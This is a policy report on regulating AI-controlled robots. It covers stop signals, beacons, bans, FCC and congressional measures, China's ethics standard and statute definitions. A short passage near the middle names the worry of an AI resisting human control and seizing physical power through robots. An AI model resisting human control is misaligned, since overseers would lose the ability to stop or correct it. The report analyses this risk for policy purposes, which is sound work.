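Ordering a robot to return works only if it can still move and obey. If its navigation software is faulty, someone has to collect it. In a factory, a technician can walk along the line. Home robots are spread across thousands of locked homes, and some owners will be on holiday or unwilling to give up a machine they rely on. If 500 technicians each visited eight homes a day, collecting 100,000 robots would take 25 working days.

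A remote stop signal would be far quicker, but it would stop every robot at once, whatever each was doing. If one stop in 1,000 ended in a fall, stopping 100,000 humanoids would cause about 100 falls, some while the robot was carrying a person. An operator could instead stop the robots in stages, or let each one put down what it was holding first. Either would be unwise if the robots were attacking people, so the rules would need at least two kinds of stop.

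### Keep-away signals and beacons

If drones had keep-away receivers, a refinery or an aircraft could broadcast a signal for them to stay clear. This would prevent accidents by robots that work properly, but a criminal could remove the receiver or build a robot without one.

Fake signals are another problem. If robots obeyed any keep-away signal, a prankster could trap a delivery robot on a street corner. Robots could instead obey only signals with a valid digital key, but someone would then have to issue keys to every site that needs protection and cancel stolen ones.

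Drafters would also have to decide what a robot does when it loses a signal it needs. If it stops, anyone with a radio jammer can shut down a warehouse, but if it carries on, a jammer can block a command to stop. Stopping is probably right for a robot on a factory floor, but not for a drone over a crowd.

A beacon that reports each robot's location and status would help people and other machines avoid collisions. Its reports would be weak evidence that a robot is harmless, because a hijacker may also be able to falsify them. Running the beacon on a separate chip that the main software can't alter would make false reports harder to send. In homes, a beacon might also let burglars work out when nobody is in, so it should probably have a short range or work only outdoors.

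The limit on wireless reception aims to remove ways for attackers to get in, but all three signal measures require receivers or transmitters, and an attacker can probe each extra receiver. The measures can coexist with that limit if each receiver accepts only a few simple messages, such as "stop" or "keep away", and can't install software.

### Least functionality

Least functionality means giving a robot only the capabilities its task needs. Vermeer and colleagues take the idea from cybersecurity, where a system that can do less is less dangerous in the wrong hands. A designer would leave out sensors, joints, arms and computing power that the job doesn't require, and regulators would ask makers to justify each addition.

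Legs are one example of a feature that could be limited. IEEE notes that some humanoids move on wheels. A robot that works only on flat floors and has a wide wheeled base doesn't have to balance, so its maker could avoid most of the problems with emergency stops. Legs might be justified in a home with stairs, but usually not in a warehouse.

Limits on a robot's abilities are strongest when the maker leaves out the hardware. Downloaded software could activate arms that the owner hasn't paid to use, but it can't add arms to a robot vacuum. Computing power is an exception, because a robot with a weak computer can still get its plans from the cloud.

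The best argument against least functionality is that people buy a general-purpose robot because they can't predict everything they will want it to do. IEEE suggests that humanoids might eventually compete with specialised machines because makers could produce one general design in large numbers. A household that needed one machine for dishes, another for laundry and a third for the garden might end up with none. Even if a regulator couldn't apply the principle to a general-purpose robot's tasks, it could still apply it to the robot's strength, speed and network access.

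Vermeer and colleagues want tighter limits for more capable robots and more sensitive places. A robot vacuum should need few rules in a home or office, but more near vulnerable people or on a military base. It should not be allowed in a military command centre or the Oval Office. Robots with high mobility, dexterous hands and enough computing power for AGI might need careful regulation generally and bans in some sensitive places.

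Rules about where robots may go are relatively easy to enforce at places that already have a guard at the door, because the guard can turn away every robot without knowing what software it runs. They are much harder to enforce in everyday life. A robot approved for its owner's kitchen can walk to a playground, where different rules might apply, so the approval would have to cover the most sensitive place the robot could easily reach or require a reliable way to keep it at home.

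### Outright bans

Some of Vermeer and colleagues' proposals would forbid a use altogether. Besides weaponised robots with AGI, they suggest that a law could ban:

- weapons on any civilian or commercial robot;
- operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials with no people involved, unless the benefits justify the extreme risk;
- large autonomous drones that could do great damage by crashing.

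The ban on weapons would have to cover what a robot does with ordinary tools as well as what its maker attaches to it, because a robot with good hands can pick up a kitchen knife or a nail gun.

A company could easily sidestep the ban on unattended work with hazardous materials by having a person do one step. At Ginkgo's robotic laboratory, people still loaded the chemicals for GPT-5's experiments. A dangerous operation with a step like that would not be completely autonomous, even if the person had no idea what the machines were making. A better rule would require someone who understands the product to approve it.

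Vermeer and colleagues recognise this problem and two others. The people affected have to agree that a ban's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, which is unlikely for most useful robots. Inspectors would also struggle to check large numbers of machines, some from makers who deliberately break the rules. Vermeer and colleagues see similar difficulties in earlier debates about banning autonomous weapons.

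Two proposals go further. *Why Embodied AI Is the Red Line We Cannot Cross* calls for a total ban, so drafters would not have to separate general models from narrow ones, but they would still have to define AI. A reader of Understanding AI suggested banning dexterous robots, which would allow driverless cars but target machines that could replace human hands.

Compliance with a dexterity ban would be easier to check than compliance with a controller ban, because anyone can see whether a robot has fingers, while the model that directs it may be running in another country. But simple grippers can already do a lot, as Apple's trials and split-hook prostheses suggest. A dexterity ban that allowed them would leave much physical work open to AI, while one that forbade them would cover a large share of the robot arms that factories already use.

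## Bans and permits already adopted or proposed

The capability of a robot's AI is hard to define or test, and governments have mostly avoided trying. Their bans and permits depend on simpler criteria: whether a robot carries a weapon, where it comes from, where it works and how it treats people. Most of these measures are still proposals. The broadest measure in force in December 2026 keeps new models of foreign-made mobile robots off the US market, whichever AI controls them.

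### Armed police robots

In February 2021 New York City's police used an unarmed robot dog, made by the US company Boston Dynamics, in an operation in the Bronx. After an outcry on social media, city council members Ben Kallos and Vanessa Gibson introduced a bill the next month. According to Human Rights Watch's *Don’t Arm Robots in Policing*, the bill would have barred the city's police from using or threatening to use an armed robot, and from using any robot in a way "substantially likely to cause death or serious physical injury".

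The rule about death and injury would also have covered a robot that picked up a knife. Neither rule depends on whether AI controls the robot. In 2016, police in Dallas killed a gunman with explosives carried by a bomb-disposal robot. The New York bill would have forbidden the same operation, even though an officer steered the robot from a distance. The bill applied only to the police, so it would not have stopped a private security company from arming its robots.

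Human Rights Watch supported the bill because it believes that a machine crosses a moral line if it selects and attacks people without meaningful human control. It also thought the industry's own rules were not enough. Boston Dynamics already forbade its customers to arm its robots or use them to harm or intimidate anyone, and several other technology companies had similar policies. But such terms only help if the maker finds out about a violation and is willing to confront the customer, and they don't bind a police force that buys its robots from a company without them.

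The council did not pass the bill before its term ended in December 2021. The police had given up the robot dog by then, but in 2023 they announced plans to bring it back. In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to let police use robots to kill in extreme emergencies. A week later, after protests, the board reversed its decision and sent the question back to a committee.

At a UN arms conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), the governments did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding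 rules. Lawmakers might still borrow the text's account of human control for civilian laws on police and security robots.

### Robots made abroad

In the US, most electronic devices need approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can import or sell them. The FCC can't approve equipment on its Covered List, a register of products that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. On 28 July 2026 the FCC (2026) added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to the list.

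The term covers ground robots that move around, connect to a network and work at least partly autonomously. The German broadcaster DW reports that they must also weigh more than two kilograms. According to a law firm's analysis, Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026), the FCC's list leaves out cars, drones, medical devices and fixed factory arms.

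The rule defines "foreign" broadly and treats allies the same way as China. To count as domestic, a robot must be made in the US, and American components must make up more than 65% of the total cost of its parts, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. A humanoid assembled in Texas with half its parts by cost from Japan would therefore count as foreign.

The agencies behind the decision gave two main reasons: dependence on foreign robots could disrupt the US economy and national security, and attackers could use the robots' network connections to spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots". Vermeer and colleagues share both worries, but where a company makes a robot is weak evidence of how well it secures the robot's software. The rule could still let an American robot with a badly protected server reach the market while requiring an exemption for a well-protected Japanese one.

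A maker can get that exemption, called a conditional approval, if the Pentagon finds that the robot does not pose an unacceptable risk. In its application, the maker must disclose its owners and suppliers and include a schedule for moving production to the United States. The schedule would help address concerns about dependence, but it would not prevent hacking.

The restriction applies only to new robot models. According to the FCC's fact sheet, shops can keep importing and selling models that were approved earlier, and owners can keep the robots they have. An owner could therefore connect a Chinese humanoid approved in 2025 to an AI model released in 2027. The fact sheet also exempts purchases and use by the federal government, so a federal office could buy a new foreign robot that a restaurant could not, unless another procurement rule prevents it.

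Three bills in Congress would cover some of what the FCC left out, or make its policy harder to reverse.

#### The GUARD Act

Representative John Moolenaar introduced the *Guarding the U.S. against Adversarial Robotics Dominance Act of 2026*, or GUARD Act, in the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026 with one Republican and one Democratic co-sponsor. It would cover two-legged and four-legged robots from companies linked to countries of concern, such as China, and software designed to control those robots. A national security agency would have one year to decide whether they pose an unacceptable risk. If it found that they did, the FCC would have to add them to its Covered List within 30 days. If no agency decided in time, the FCC would have to list them all.

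That default makes a ban the easiest outcome for an agency that is short of time or afraid of blame. An agency that cleared a robot would have to send Congress a report, and every other national security agency would then have to review the decision within 180 days.

The bill also defines a linked company broadly, to include any company that has a technology sharing or licensing agreement with a company from a country of concern. Read literally, that could include an American firm that licenses a gear design from China, although a closing clause limits the bill to countries of concern.

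The bill was still in committee in September, according to PolicyRisk's *GUARD Act of 2026* (2026). The FCC has since done much of what the bill would do, and its action covers robots from every foreign country. In the Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar on the FCC's Move to Block New Chinese Robots* (2026), Moolenaar still urged Congress to pass the bill because a future administration could not easily change a federal law. He wants to keep out robots with hidden access that could send sensitive data to the Chinese Communist Party.

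#### The military purchasing ban

Section 163 of the annual defence bill, which the House passed on 22 July 2026, would ban the military from buying some humanoid robots. This section is also called the GUARD Act, but its full name, according to Cleary Trade Watch, is the Guarding Unregulated AI Robots from Deployment Act.

The version of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) that went to the full House in June would bar the Pentagon from buying, leasing or otherwise obtaining humanoid robots made by companies from adversary countries. The ban would also cover humanoids that use such a company's software, AI models, cloud services or remote updates, even if an American company built the body. It would apply only to new contracts, so the Pentagon could keep any robots it already had. The Pentagon could also get a waiver to study a banned robot, as long as the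 robot stayed physically isolated and off its working networks.

Chen (2026), in *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*, reports that the House acted because of concerns about national security and data privacy, and that the ban would not affect commercial sales. Cleary Trade Watch expects the ban to have little practical effect because other rules already restrict what the Pentagon buys.

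It is unclear whether the House's ban will become law. The House put it in title I of its bill, which covers procurement. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiated from the House and Senate versions, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The ban is in neither title I nor title II, which covers research, of that text. The negotiators may have dropped it or moved it to a later title. Even if it survived, Congress would still have to pass the bill.

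#### The Humanoid ROBOT Act

U.S. Senators Bill Cassidy and Chris Coons introduced the *Humanoid Robotics Oversight and Blocking of Obtainment from Totalitarians Act of 2025* in November 2025. It would bar every federal executive agency from buying humanoid robots made by companies from countries of concern, and bar contractors from using these robots to carry out federal contracts. The Secretary of Defense could waive the ban for research or national security.

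The bill would also cover investment. If a Chinese company bought even a small stake in an American humanoid maker, the parties would have to declare it to the committee that screens foreign investment, even if the stake gave the company no control.

Senator Bill Cassidy introduced the Humanoid ROBOT Act to keep the US lead in robotics and protect American systems from hostile countries, according to his office's *Cassidy Introduces Legislation to Protect Americans from Foreign Robots* (2025). PolicySoup's *Humanoid ROBOT Act of 2025* (2025) lists the bill as still in committee. A related proposal, the American Security Robotics Act, would ban federal agencies from buying or operating a wider range of ground robots from hostile countries, according to the Office of Senator Cotton.

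### Permits for humanoids in San Mateo County

San Mateo County, south of San Francisco, may become the first place in the United States to require a permit for humanoid robots at work. On 11 August 2026 its Board of Supervisors unanimously adopted a resolution by Supervisor Ray Mueller. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026) lists permits, emergency kill switches, fire safety measures and tracking of job losses as "new requirements".

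Companies don't have to meet any of these requirements yet. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reports that the resolution directs county staff to draft an ordinance, which the board would then have to adopt. As of early December, there were no reports that the board had adopted one.

Mueller's reasons are mostly practical. According to the Palo Alto Daily Post's *County supervisor wants to regulate humanoid robots* (2026), he worries about battery fires that keep reheating and need special equipment to put out. Permit fees could help pay for that equipment. He also thinks humanoids can be unpredictable and could get in the way during an evacuation. If they replace service workers, the county might have to provide more social services with less tax money.

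These concerns are reasonable, but few are specific to humanoids. A wheeled robot with the same battery could burn just as badly, and a row of ordering screens could replace as many waiters. A permit based on battery size would deal with fires more directly. Humanoids do need a special kill switch rule that requires a controlled stop instead of a simple power cut.

A permit is also more flexible than a ban. The county could allow a robot to carry plates in a restaurant but not to work beside a deep fryer, and it could change the conditions after an accident. But if every county wrote its own conditions, a robot maker might have to meet dozens of different sets.

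### Driverless cars and human operators

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide and said the incidents had involved no collisions or injuries. Its cars were still running on city streets a week later.

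California limited the order to the roads where the cars had made these mistakes, so the city service, which has the best evidence behind it, can continue. Passengers who used the freeway rides will probably travel with human drivers instead. Waymo's figures exclude freeways, so they can't show whether that makes these passengers safer.

In 2023 and 2024, California's legislature passed bills that would have required a human safety operator in self-driving trucks weighing more than about 10,000 pounds. Supporters argued that the bills would protect other drivers and truckers' jobs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both, arguing that the state's vehicle regulator already had enough authority.

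A much older rule of this kind, Section 50.54 of the US nuclear regulations, requires a licensed operator at a nuclear reactor's controls whenever the reactor is running. Only licensed people may operate controls that directly affect the reactor's power, with narrow exceptions for training. The government has been revising its nuclear regulations since 2025, so the wording may change.

The nuclear rule specifies who may operate the controls, so it avoids many of the problems with a ban on AI in controllers. It doesn't have to define AI or separate a general model from a narrow one, and an AI wouldn't qualify however well it could run a reactor. But the operator could still follow an AI's advice without checking it.

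Requiring a licensed operator for every robot would also be expensive. A power plant can afford one on every shift because a single reactor produces a huge amount of electricity. A household that had to employ an operator for its robot could hire that person to do the housework instead. For other industrial equipment, CISA and its partners recommend keeping a human in the loop, but their guidance is not binding.

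### China's rules on how humanoids behave

China's industry ministry plans to write a mandatory national standard for the ethical design of humanoid robots, which would govern how they treat the people who use them. On 2 December 2026 it announced a public consultation on this plan, according to Zhou and Zhang (2026) in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, a report from the state news agency Xinhua. The consultation runs from 3 to 9 December, and no company has to comply with the standard yet.

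The planned standard would cover a robot's whole life, from design to disposal. Among other things, it would require makers to:

- have the robot keep reminding people that it is a robot while it is switched on;
- get the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact;
- provide a single control that turns off its emotional mode;
- prevent the robot from encouraging emotional dependence;
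- protect privacy automatically in private settings, and delete personal data after a set time;
- give each robot a unique code that nobody can alter.

According to Zhou and Zhang, humanoid robots are spreading quickly into elderly care, child care and companionship at home, while the industry has no uniform, binding ethical rules. Slashdot's *China Seeks To Regulate Relationships Between Humans and Robots* (2026) quotes a BBC report in which a Chinese ministry warns that distorted emotional bonds with robots threaten people's dignity and wellbeing. The ministry also recognises that companionship can help people, particularly the elderly, and wants basic safety and companionship functions to be available at no extra charge.

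The rule on physical contact addresses a harm that speed and force limits miss, because an unwanted touch can be slow and gentle. But it needs exceptions, because someone who has fainted in the bath can't confirm, and a person with dementia might confirm without understanding. The ministry would also have to define contact narrowly enough that a care robot doesn't have to ask permission repeatedly while helping someone get dressed.

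"Emotional dependence" will be even harder to define. A person who misses their robot while it is being repaired might depend on it or might just like it. An inspector would find the reminder and the off switch much easier to check.

The ministry is consulting on eight other mandatory standards at the same time, including ones for electrical and mechanical safety. These could reduce injuries more than the ethics standard would. They may also affect robots used outside China, because a maker might build all its robots to the same standard. China makes more humanoids than any other country and expects to produce over 100,000 this year, according to the BBC report.

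### Whether any measure depends on the AI's capability

None of these measures restricts a robot because its AI is too capable. Several cover only robots with some AI or autonomy, but the degree doesn't affect whether they apply.

| Measure | Status | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| New York City bill on armed police robots | Not passed | None |
| FCC ban on new foreign-made mobile robots | In force since July 2026 | The robot must be at least partly autonomous |
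| GUARD Act | In committee when last reported | It also covers control software from countries of concern |
| Military purchasing ban | Passed by the House, but in neither title I nor title II of the negotiated bill | The robot must be able to operate using AI, and its AI can't come from an adversary country |
| Humanoid ROBOT Act | In committee when last reported | The robot must use AI and understand language |
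| San Mateo County permits | Staff told to draft an ordinance | Mueller's proposal covers autonomous and semi-autonomous robots |
| California's freeway order | Issued in November 2026 | The software's driving mistakes led to it |
| Chinese ethics standard | Consultation on the plan | It would limit how the robot treats its user |

The military purchasing ban comes closest to regulating the model itself, but it does so based on the model's country of origin. It would probably bar the Pentagon from buying an American-built humanoid that ran Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a Chinese model. The ban would not apply if the same robot ran Claude Opus 5.5, which did better in Apple's tests.

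California's order restricted Waymo's cars because they handled some situations badly, so better software would be a reason to let them back on the freeways. A capability limit would do the opposite, becoming stricter as the software improved.

Most of the reasons lawmakers gave for these measures don't require a limit on AI capability. A simple program can send video to a foreign government, and a battery can catch fire with no AI at all. The worry about an AI that resists human control does depend on capability, but lawmakers hardly mentioned it in their stated reasons. At the San Mateo meeting, Holly Elmore of the campaign group Pause AI supported the resolution but said it is hard to anticipate everything that could go wrong. Her group instead wants to pause development of the most advanced AI.

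Some measures might still affect that danger by accident. The FCC's ban could slow the spread of robots in the United States, which would leave AI dependent on human workers for longer. But the exemption process pushes foreign makers to build robot factories in the country, which could later speed up the spread.

A permit system would be the easiest of these measures to adapt. San Mateo County could ask each applicant which AI model plans the robot's actions, whether the model runs on the robot or in a data centre, and who can change it. Applicants could answer in a few minutes, and before anyone drafted a rule on very capable models, the county would know which robots it would affect.

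## How a statute could define the machines it covers

A statute has to specify in advance which machines it covers, whereas a permit office can ask about each machine it reviews. A few words in the definition can greatly change a statute's scope. The FCC described its restriction on foreign-made robots as covering "mobile robots, such as humanoids and quadrupeds". K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) points out that the definition also covers robot vacuums and lawn mowers, and Consumer Reports notes that it includes toys that can move around. The sponsors of two bills in Congress worry about spying through Chinese robots, but the bills' definitions may leave out machines with the same cameras and network connections.

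### Silhouettes and leg counts

Under the Humanoid ROBOT Act, a robot must meet four tests to count as a humanoid. It must use "integrated" AI, be able to do tasks associated with human activities, and understand spoken or written commands. It must also have a head, torso, arms and legs, "or any configuration that resembles a human silhouette".

*Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* (Alden and Michael, 2026) points out that this leaves it unclear whether a statute would cover two-armed robots on wheels, which some people call mermaids. Companies including Dexmate, Sunday, AGIBOT and Unitree make them. A court would have to decide whether a human torso on a wheeled base has a human silhouette, even though the wheels don't affect whether the robot can send video abroad.

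The language test is easier to get around. A maker could sell a humanoid that takes orders only from buttons on a tablet, and the buyer could connect a language model later. The maker of a robot that gets its plans from a data centre could also argue that the robot's AI isn't "integrated".

The GUARD Act would instead cover robots that use "2 or 4 articulated limbs" to move on the ground and that operate at a distance from a person, whether autonomously or on command. This would include a teleoperated humanoid but not a six-legged robot, or a two-armed robot on wheels, because its arms don't move it along the ground. The bill sets no minimum size, so it might cover a remote-controlled toy dog with four jointed legs if a Chinese company made it.

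The bill's clause on software "designed to control" these robots covers a program built to make them walk, but probably not a general-purpose model, even while that model is controlling a humanoid.

Michael Robbins, head of the robotics and drone industry association AUVSI, supports the bill. In *Testimony of Michael Robbins* (2026), he warns that a mobile robot carries its sensors "wherever its legs, wheels, or tracks can go". This fairly describes the spying risk, but it is also a good argument against defining the covered robots by how many legs they have. AUVSI suggested refinements to the bill, including some on other ground robots.

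### Movement, hands and data rates

Other drafters mostly don't define the machines by shape. The American Security Robotics Act, a bill in the U.S. Congress, starts its definition with any unmanned machine that can move on the ground, as does an amendment to the defence bill published by the House Rules Committee (2026). This avoids having to define a silhouette, but a robot vacuum could meet both definitions. That breadth matters less in a rule on government purchases than it would in a rule for every household.

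Whether the military purchasing ban in the House's defence bill covers a robot depends partly on whether the robot has arms. The amendment that proposed the ban, in the House Armed Services Committee's *Chairman's Mark En Bloc #1* (2026), defines a "humanoid" as a networked robot with dexterous arms that can operate using AI and is "designed for general-purpose interaction" in places where people are. It doesn't mention legs, so a two-armed robot on wheels would count and a robot dog without an arm would not. The word "designed" is the weak point, because a maker could market a general-purpose robot as a laundry machine to avoid the ban.

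The FCC's definition relies more on numbers. According to Cooley (2026), a covered robot must:

- be able to move on the ground;
- operate at a distance from a person, on commands or in response to sensor data;
- weigh more than 4.4 pounds (two kilograms), including any dock;
- contain a sensor, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls it, either on board or remotely.

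Cleary Trade Watch describes the rule as covering only robots with at least some autonomy, but the wording Cooley sets out seems to cover teleoperated robots too.

Numbers leave less to argue about, but they have to fit the harm. Counting the dock brings in a 1.5 kg vacuum with a 1 kg dock, although the dock can't run into anyone. The data rate makes sense for a camera that might stream video abroad, but less for remote control. Suppose a cloud model looks at one compressed 50-kilobyte image every five seconds, which is about the pace of some general-purpose models today. The robot has to send only

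50,000 × 8 ÷ 5 = 80,000 bits per second,

or 80 kilobits, well below the threshold. A maker could fit a slower radio, and the robot could still take its orders from a data centre.

### Separate definitions for bodies and software

Alden and Michael argue that laws should regulate a robot's autonomy rather than its shape. They suspect that legislators use shape as a stand-in for autonomy because they have no good definition of autonomy. The international standard for robot vocabulary, ISO 8373, suggests judging autonomy by "the quality of decision-making" and independence from humans, which is little help to a court.

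The Foundation for American Innovation, where both work, published an alternative in July 2026. It has separate definitions for hardware and control systems, which drafters combine. The hardware terms include "mobile robot" and "manipulation robot", and a machine that is both is a "mobile manipulation robot". That category includes both humanoids and two-armed robots on wheels, so it doesn't depend on whether a robot looks human. A "quadrupedal robot" is any robot with more than two legs, including six-legged ones. The control-system terms are the three levels of autonomy (non-autonomous, low and high).

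The foundation describes three ways to scope a bill with these definitions:

- **The deployed combination**, meaning "a robot operating under a high-autonomy control system". This targets what the robot is doing now, so a scripted humanoid is free of the rule until its owner installs new software. It is the most precise option, but an inspector's finding on Monday may be wrong by Tuesday.
- **The hardware capability**, meaning "a robot capable of running a high-autonomy control system". An inspector can check this before sale. But if the software has to run on board, a robot with a weak computer and a planner in the cloud escapes. If cloud software counts, nearly every robot with a network interface is covered.
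- **The software alone**, meaning "a high-autonomy robotic control system". This allows rules for developers before any robot uses their product. It suits a model trained for robots, but a general-purpose model arguably isn't a robotic control system until a customer connects it to one, and its developer may never find out.

A statute can use more than one of these definitions. For example, it could require makers to register capable hardware, but put conditions on owners only while a high-autonomy system is in control.

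### Gaps in the framework

The foundation leaves cars, aircraft and watercraft out of its definition of a robot because it expects separate laws to regulate them. This makes sense for preventing accidents, since cars and aircraft already have their own regulators, but it leaves a serious gap if the aim is to keep physical power away from a very capable AI, which could also use trucks and drones.

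The exclusions also produce odd results. US law defines a motor vehicle as a vehicle built mainly for public roads, so a driverless mining truck would probably count as a robot while a similar truck built for the highway would not. A robot must also move "only by means of contact with the ground". Read literally, that wording would let a maker take a robot dog out of the definition by adding a propeller for swimming.

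The autonomy test has deeper problems. A high-autonomy system generates sequences of actions that a human did not "individually" pre-specify, and decides for itself which objects to handle. Suppose a kitchen robot can perform 20 different actions. The number of possible six-step sequences is

20⁶ = 64 million.

A maker could have a program list all the robot's possible actions, get an engineer to sign the list, and argue that the robot only selects from it. The word "individually" is a good defence against this, but a court would have to decide how closely the engineer needed to review each action.

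The test also depends on where an action ends and a task begins. If a maker calls loading the dishwasher an action instead of a task, the same work counts as motion planning, which needs only low autonomy. Inspecting the software may not resolve this, because a vision-language-action model may not produce a separate plan.

A fixed script that an AI wrote fits none of the three levels, because no human planned it and it neither adapts its movements nor generates new sequences while it runs.

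A single software update can also move thousands of robots from low autonomy to high. The FCC's rule offers a partial model. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that, until at least January 2029, makers may update the software on previously approved robots to reduce harm to consumers, but the permission doesn't cover hardware changes. A robot statute could similarly let makers release security patches freely but treat an update that adds action planning as a new product. The regulator would need to check updates that do both. Such a rule wouldn't help when a customer connects a cloud model to a robot's existing interface.

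Even with these gaps, the framework is a better starting point than a definition based on a robot's shape or number of legs. Its hard cases are mostly about who or what decides the robot's actions, which is at least relevant to the danger from a very capable AI.

### Six possible triggers

Drafters could use criteria other than shape and autonomy. The table compares the main options and gives rough judgements of what each would cost to check.

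| Trigger | What an inspector would check | Cost | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | The robot's appearance | Very low | Replace the legs with wheels |
| Autonomy | Software, logs and behaviour | High, and repeated after updates | Relabel tasks as actions |
| Force or energy | Weight, top speed and a push test | Fairly low | Cap the speed in software and lift the cap later |
| Number of units | Sales and connection records | Low if companies are honest | Split the fleet between models or subsidiaries |
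| Place of use | Entrances or location records | Low at guarded sites, high elsewhere | Move the robot after approval |
| Capability of the AI model | Tests with several kinds of surrounding software | Very high | Give a weaker model a stronger one's notes and code |

Kinetic energy is an easy way to separate robots that can knock someone over from those that can't. With a limit of 10 joules, the vacuum in the earlier example (0.2 joules) is far below the limit and the walking humanoid (79 joules) is far above it, so small measurement errors wouldn't change how either is classified. To stay under the limit, the 70 kg humanoid would have to move at no more than about 0.53 metres per second. The test should use the highest speed the hardware can reach, even if the software sets a lower limit. But kinetic energy has little to do with spying, and it is a poor guide to the harm a robot could do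 with a knife.

A law that limits the number of robots must define which robots count toward the limit. Alden reports in *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots* that companies and research institutions can import up to 4,000 units of a robot for testing and development without the usual FCC approval, and that the FCC has proposed cutting this to 40. The limit applies to each model separately, so an importer with ten models could bring in 40,000 robots now, or 400 under the proposal. If the worry is that many robots will fail or be hijacked at the same time, a law should count all the robots that take updates or commands from the same source, regardless of model.

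A statute that covers robots by place of use needs to define the place. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), a proposal from Representative Biggs of South Carolina, would bar the Pentagon from operating certain Chinese robots in any "sensitive operational environment" but doesn't define that phrase. The amendment lists four-legged, wheeled and tracked robots but not two-legged ones, so a walking humanoid would be covered only if the Secretary of Defense added it.

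Of the possible triggers for a law, the AI model's capability is the most closely related to the worry about losing control of AI, but it is also the hardest to measure. *Our Proposed Bill*, a campaign group's draft, defines models by their training instead of by test results. It would cover robots that run a "large behavior model", meaning AI trained on "substantial datasets" of human actions, surroundings or sensor readings. The draft gives no number for "substantial", so it could cover almost any modern robot model, including weak ones. Using tests would also be difficult, because a model's score depends heavily on the software around it.

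It makes sense to start with the triggers that are easiest to check. Consumer robots outsell full-size humanoids by thousands to one. If weight, speed and the lack of an arm rule out most consumer robots, the regulator has to answer the harder questions about software only for the machines that remain.

### One clause, revised once

Suppose legislators want to set conditions on robots that an AI could use for many kinds of physical work around people. With the foundation's definitions, the scope clause could be very short:

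> This Act applies to any robot operating under a high-autonomy control system.

The clause correctly excludes a fixed factory arm that follows a script and a warehouse cart that steers around boxes on preset errands, while covering a two-armed robot on wheels that plans its own chores.

It is less clear whether the statute would cover a 3D printer. The printer counts as a robot under the foundation's definitions, and when someone prints a cup, software works out thousands of movements that nobody specified individually. A court would probably exclude the printer because it doesn't choose which objects to handle, but its maker might have to go to court to find out. A robot vacuum that decides which rooms to clean raises a similar question.

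Leaving out the teleoperated humanoid is a more serious error, because its owner could hand control to an AI as soon as the inspector has gone. The clause should cover the humanoid run by a cloud model, but the robot's maker could argue that its own control system only follows commands.

The FCC has already dealt with a similar problem in its rule on power inverters, the devices that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. Cooley reports that the original definition confused the industry, and the FCC replaced it after 23 days. The new version covers an inverter that contains a part for remote communication or is "designed, equipped or configured to accept" one, so a maker can't escape by selling the part separately. The robot clause can borrow those words:

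> This Act applies to any mobile manipulation robot that can exceed 10 joules of kinetic energy or 100 newtons of force and that either operates under a high-autonomy control system or is designed, equipped or configured to accept commands from one, wherever that system runs.

| Machine | First clause | Revised clause |
|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | Probably out | Out, because it has no arm |
| Fixed factory arm | Out | Out, because it can't move around |
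| 3D printer | Arguable | Out, because it can't move around |
| Warehouse cart | Out | Out, because it has no arm |
| Wheeled two-armed robot | In | In |
| Humanoid under teleoperation | Out | In, if other software can send it commands |
| Humanoid run by a cloud model | Probably in | In |

The revision settles most of the doubtful cases, but it could also cover a bomb-disposal robot that only a police officer ever steers, if the robot has an interface that other software can use. Lawmakers could reduce the resulting burden by applying most of the Act's conditions only while an AI is in control.

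The clause also leaves out every fixed arm, including one that a leading AI model controls in a chemistry laboratory. That exclusion is acceptable in a law about robots that move among people, but dangerous laboratories would need a separate rule. Ordinary workplace safety rules would have to cover heavy warehouse carts, which could still run someone over.

A company might also sell a wheeled base and an arm separately, since neither is a mobile manipulation robot until a customer bolts them together. The FCC's rule has a similar gap because, according to Sidley, it doesn't cover an actuator or battery sold on its own. The Act could treat whoever joins the parts as the maker.

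The limits of 10 joules and 100 newtons are only illustrations, and a light robot with a knife could hurt someone without reaching either. Legislators could put the numbers in a schedule that the regulator may change after public notice, and keep the rest of the definition in the Act. The regulator could then correct a bad threshold in weeks, as the FCC did with inverters, but adding robot vacuums would require a new law. Biggs's amendment has a weaker safeguard. The Secretary of Defense would review and update the whole definition every year, but would have to notify Congress in advance only of changes to a related list of Chinese companies.

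## Testing, liability and enforcement in a robot statute

Once a statute has defined the machines it covers, it needs to set duties for the companies that make, sell and run them. Europe already has many such duties, but legislators wrote most of them for machines with a fixed job. These duties work poorly when a robot gains abilities after sale or takes orders from another company's computers.

For each of twelve risks, Perlo and colleagues checked how well US, EU and UK policies cover traditional robots, driverless vehicles and software agents. Coverage was seriously lacking for all three technologies on five risks: job losses, inequality, concentrated power, emotional attachment and wider social change. Accidents, malicious harm, privacy and liability had at least partial coverage. On safety, they see the biggest gaps in certification, reliable tests of what a robot can do, and monitoring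 after sale. They wrote this in 2025, before the EU changed part of its law.

### Europe's timetable

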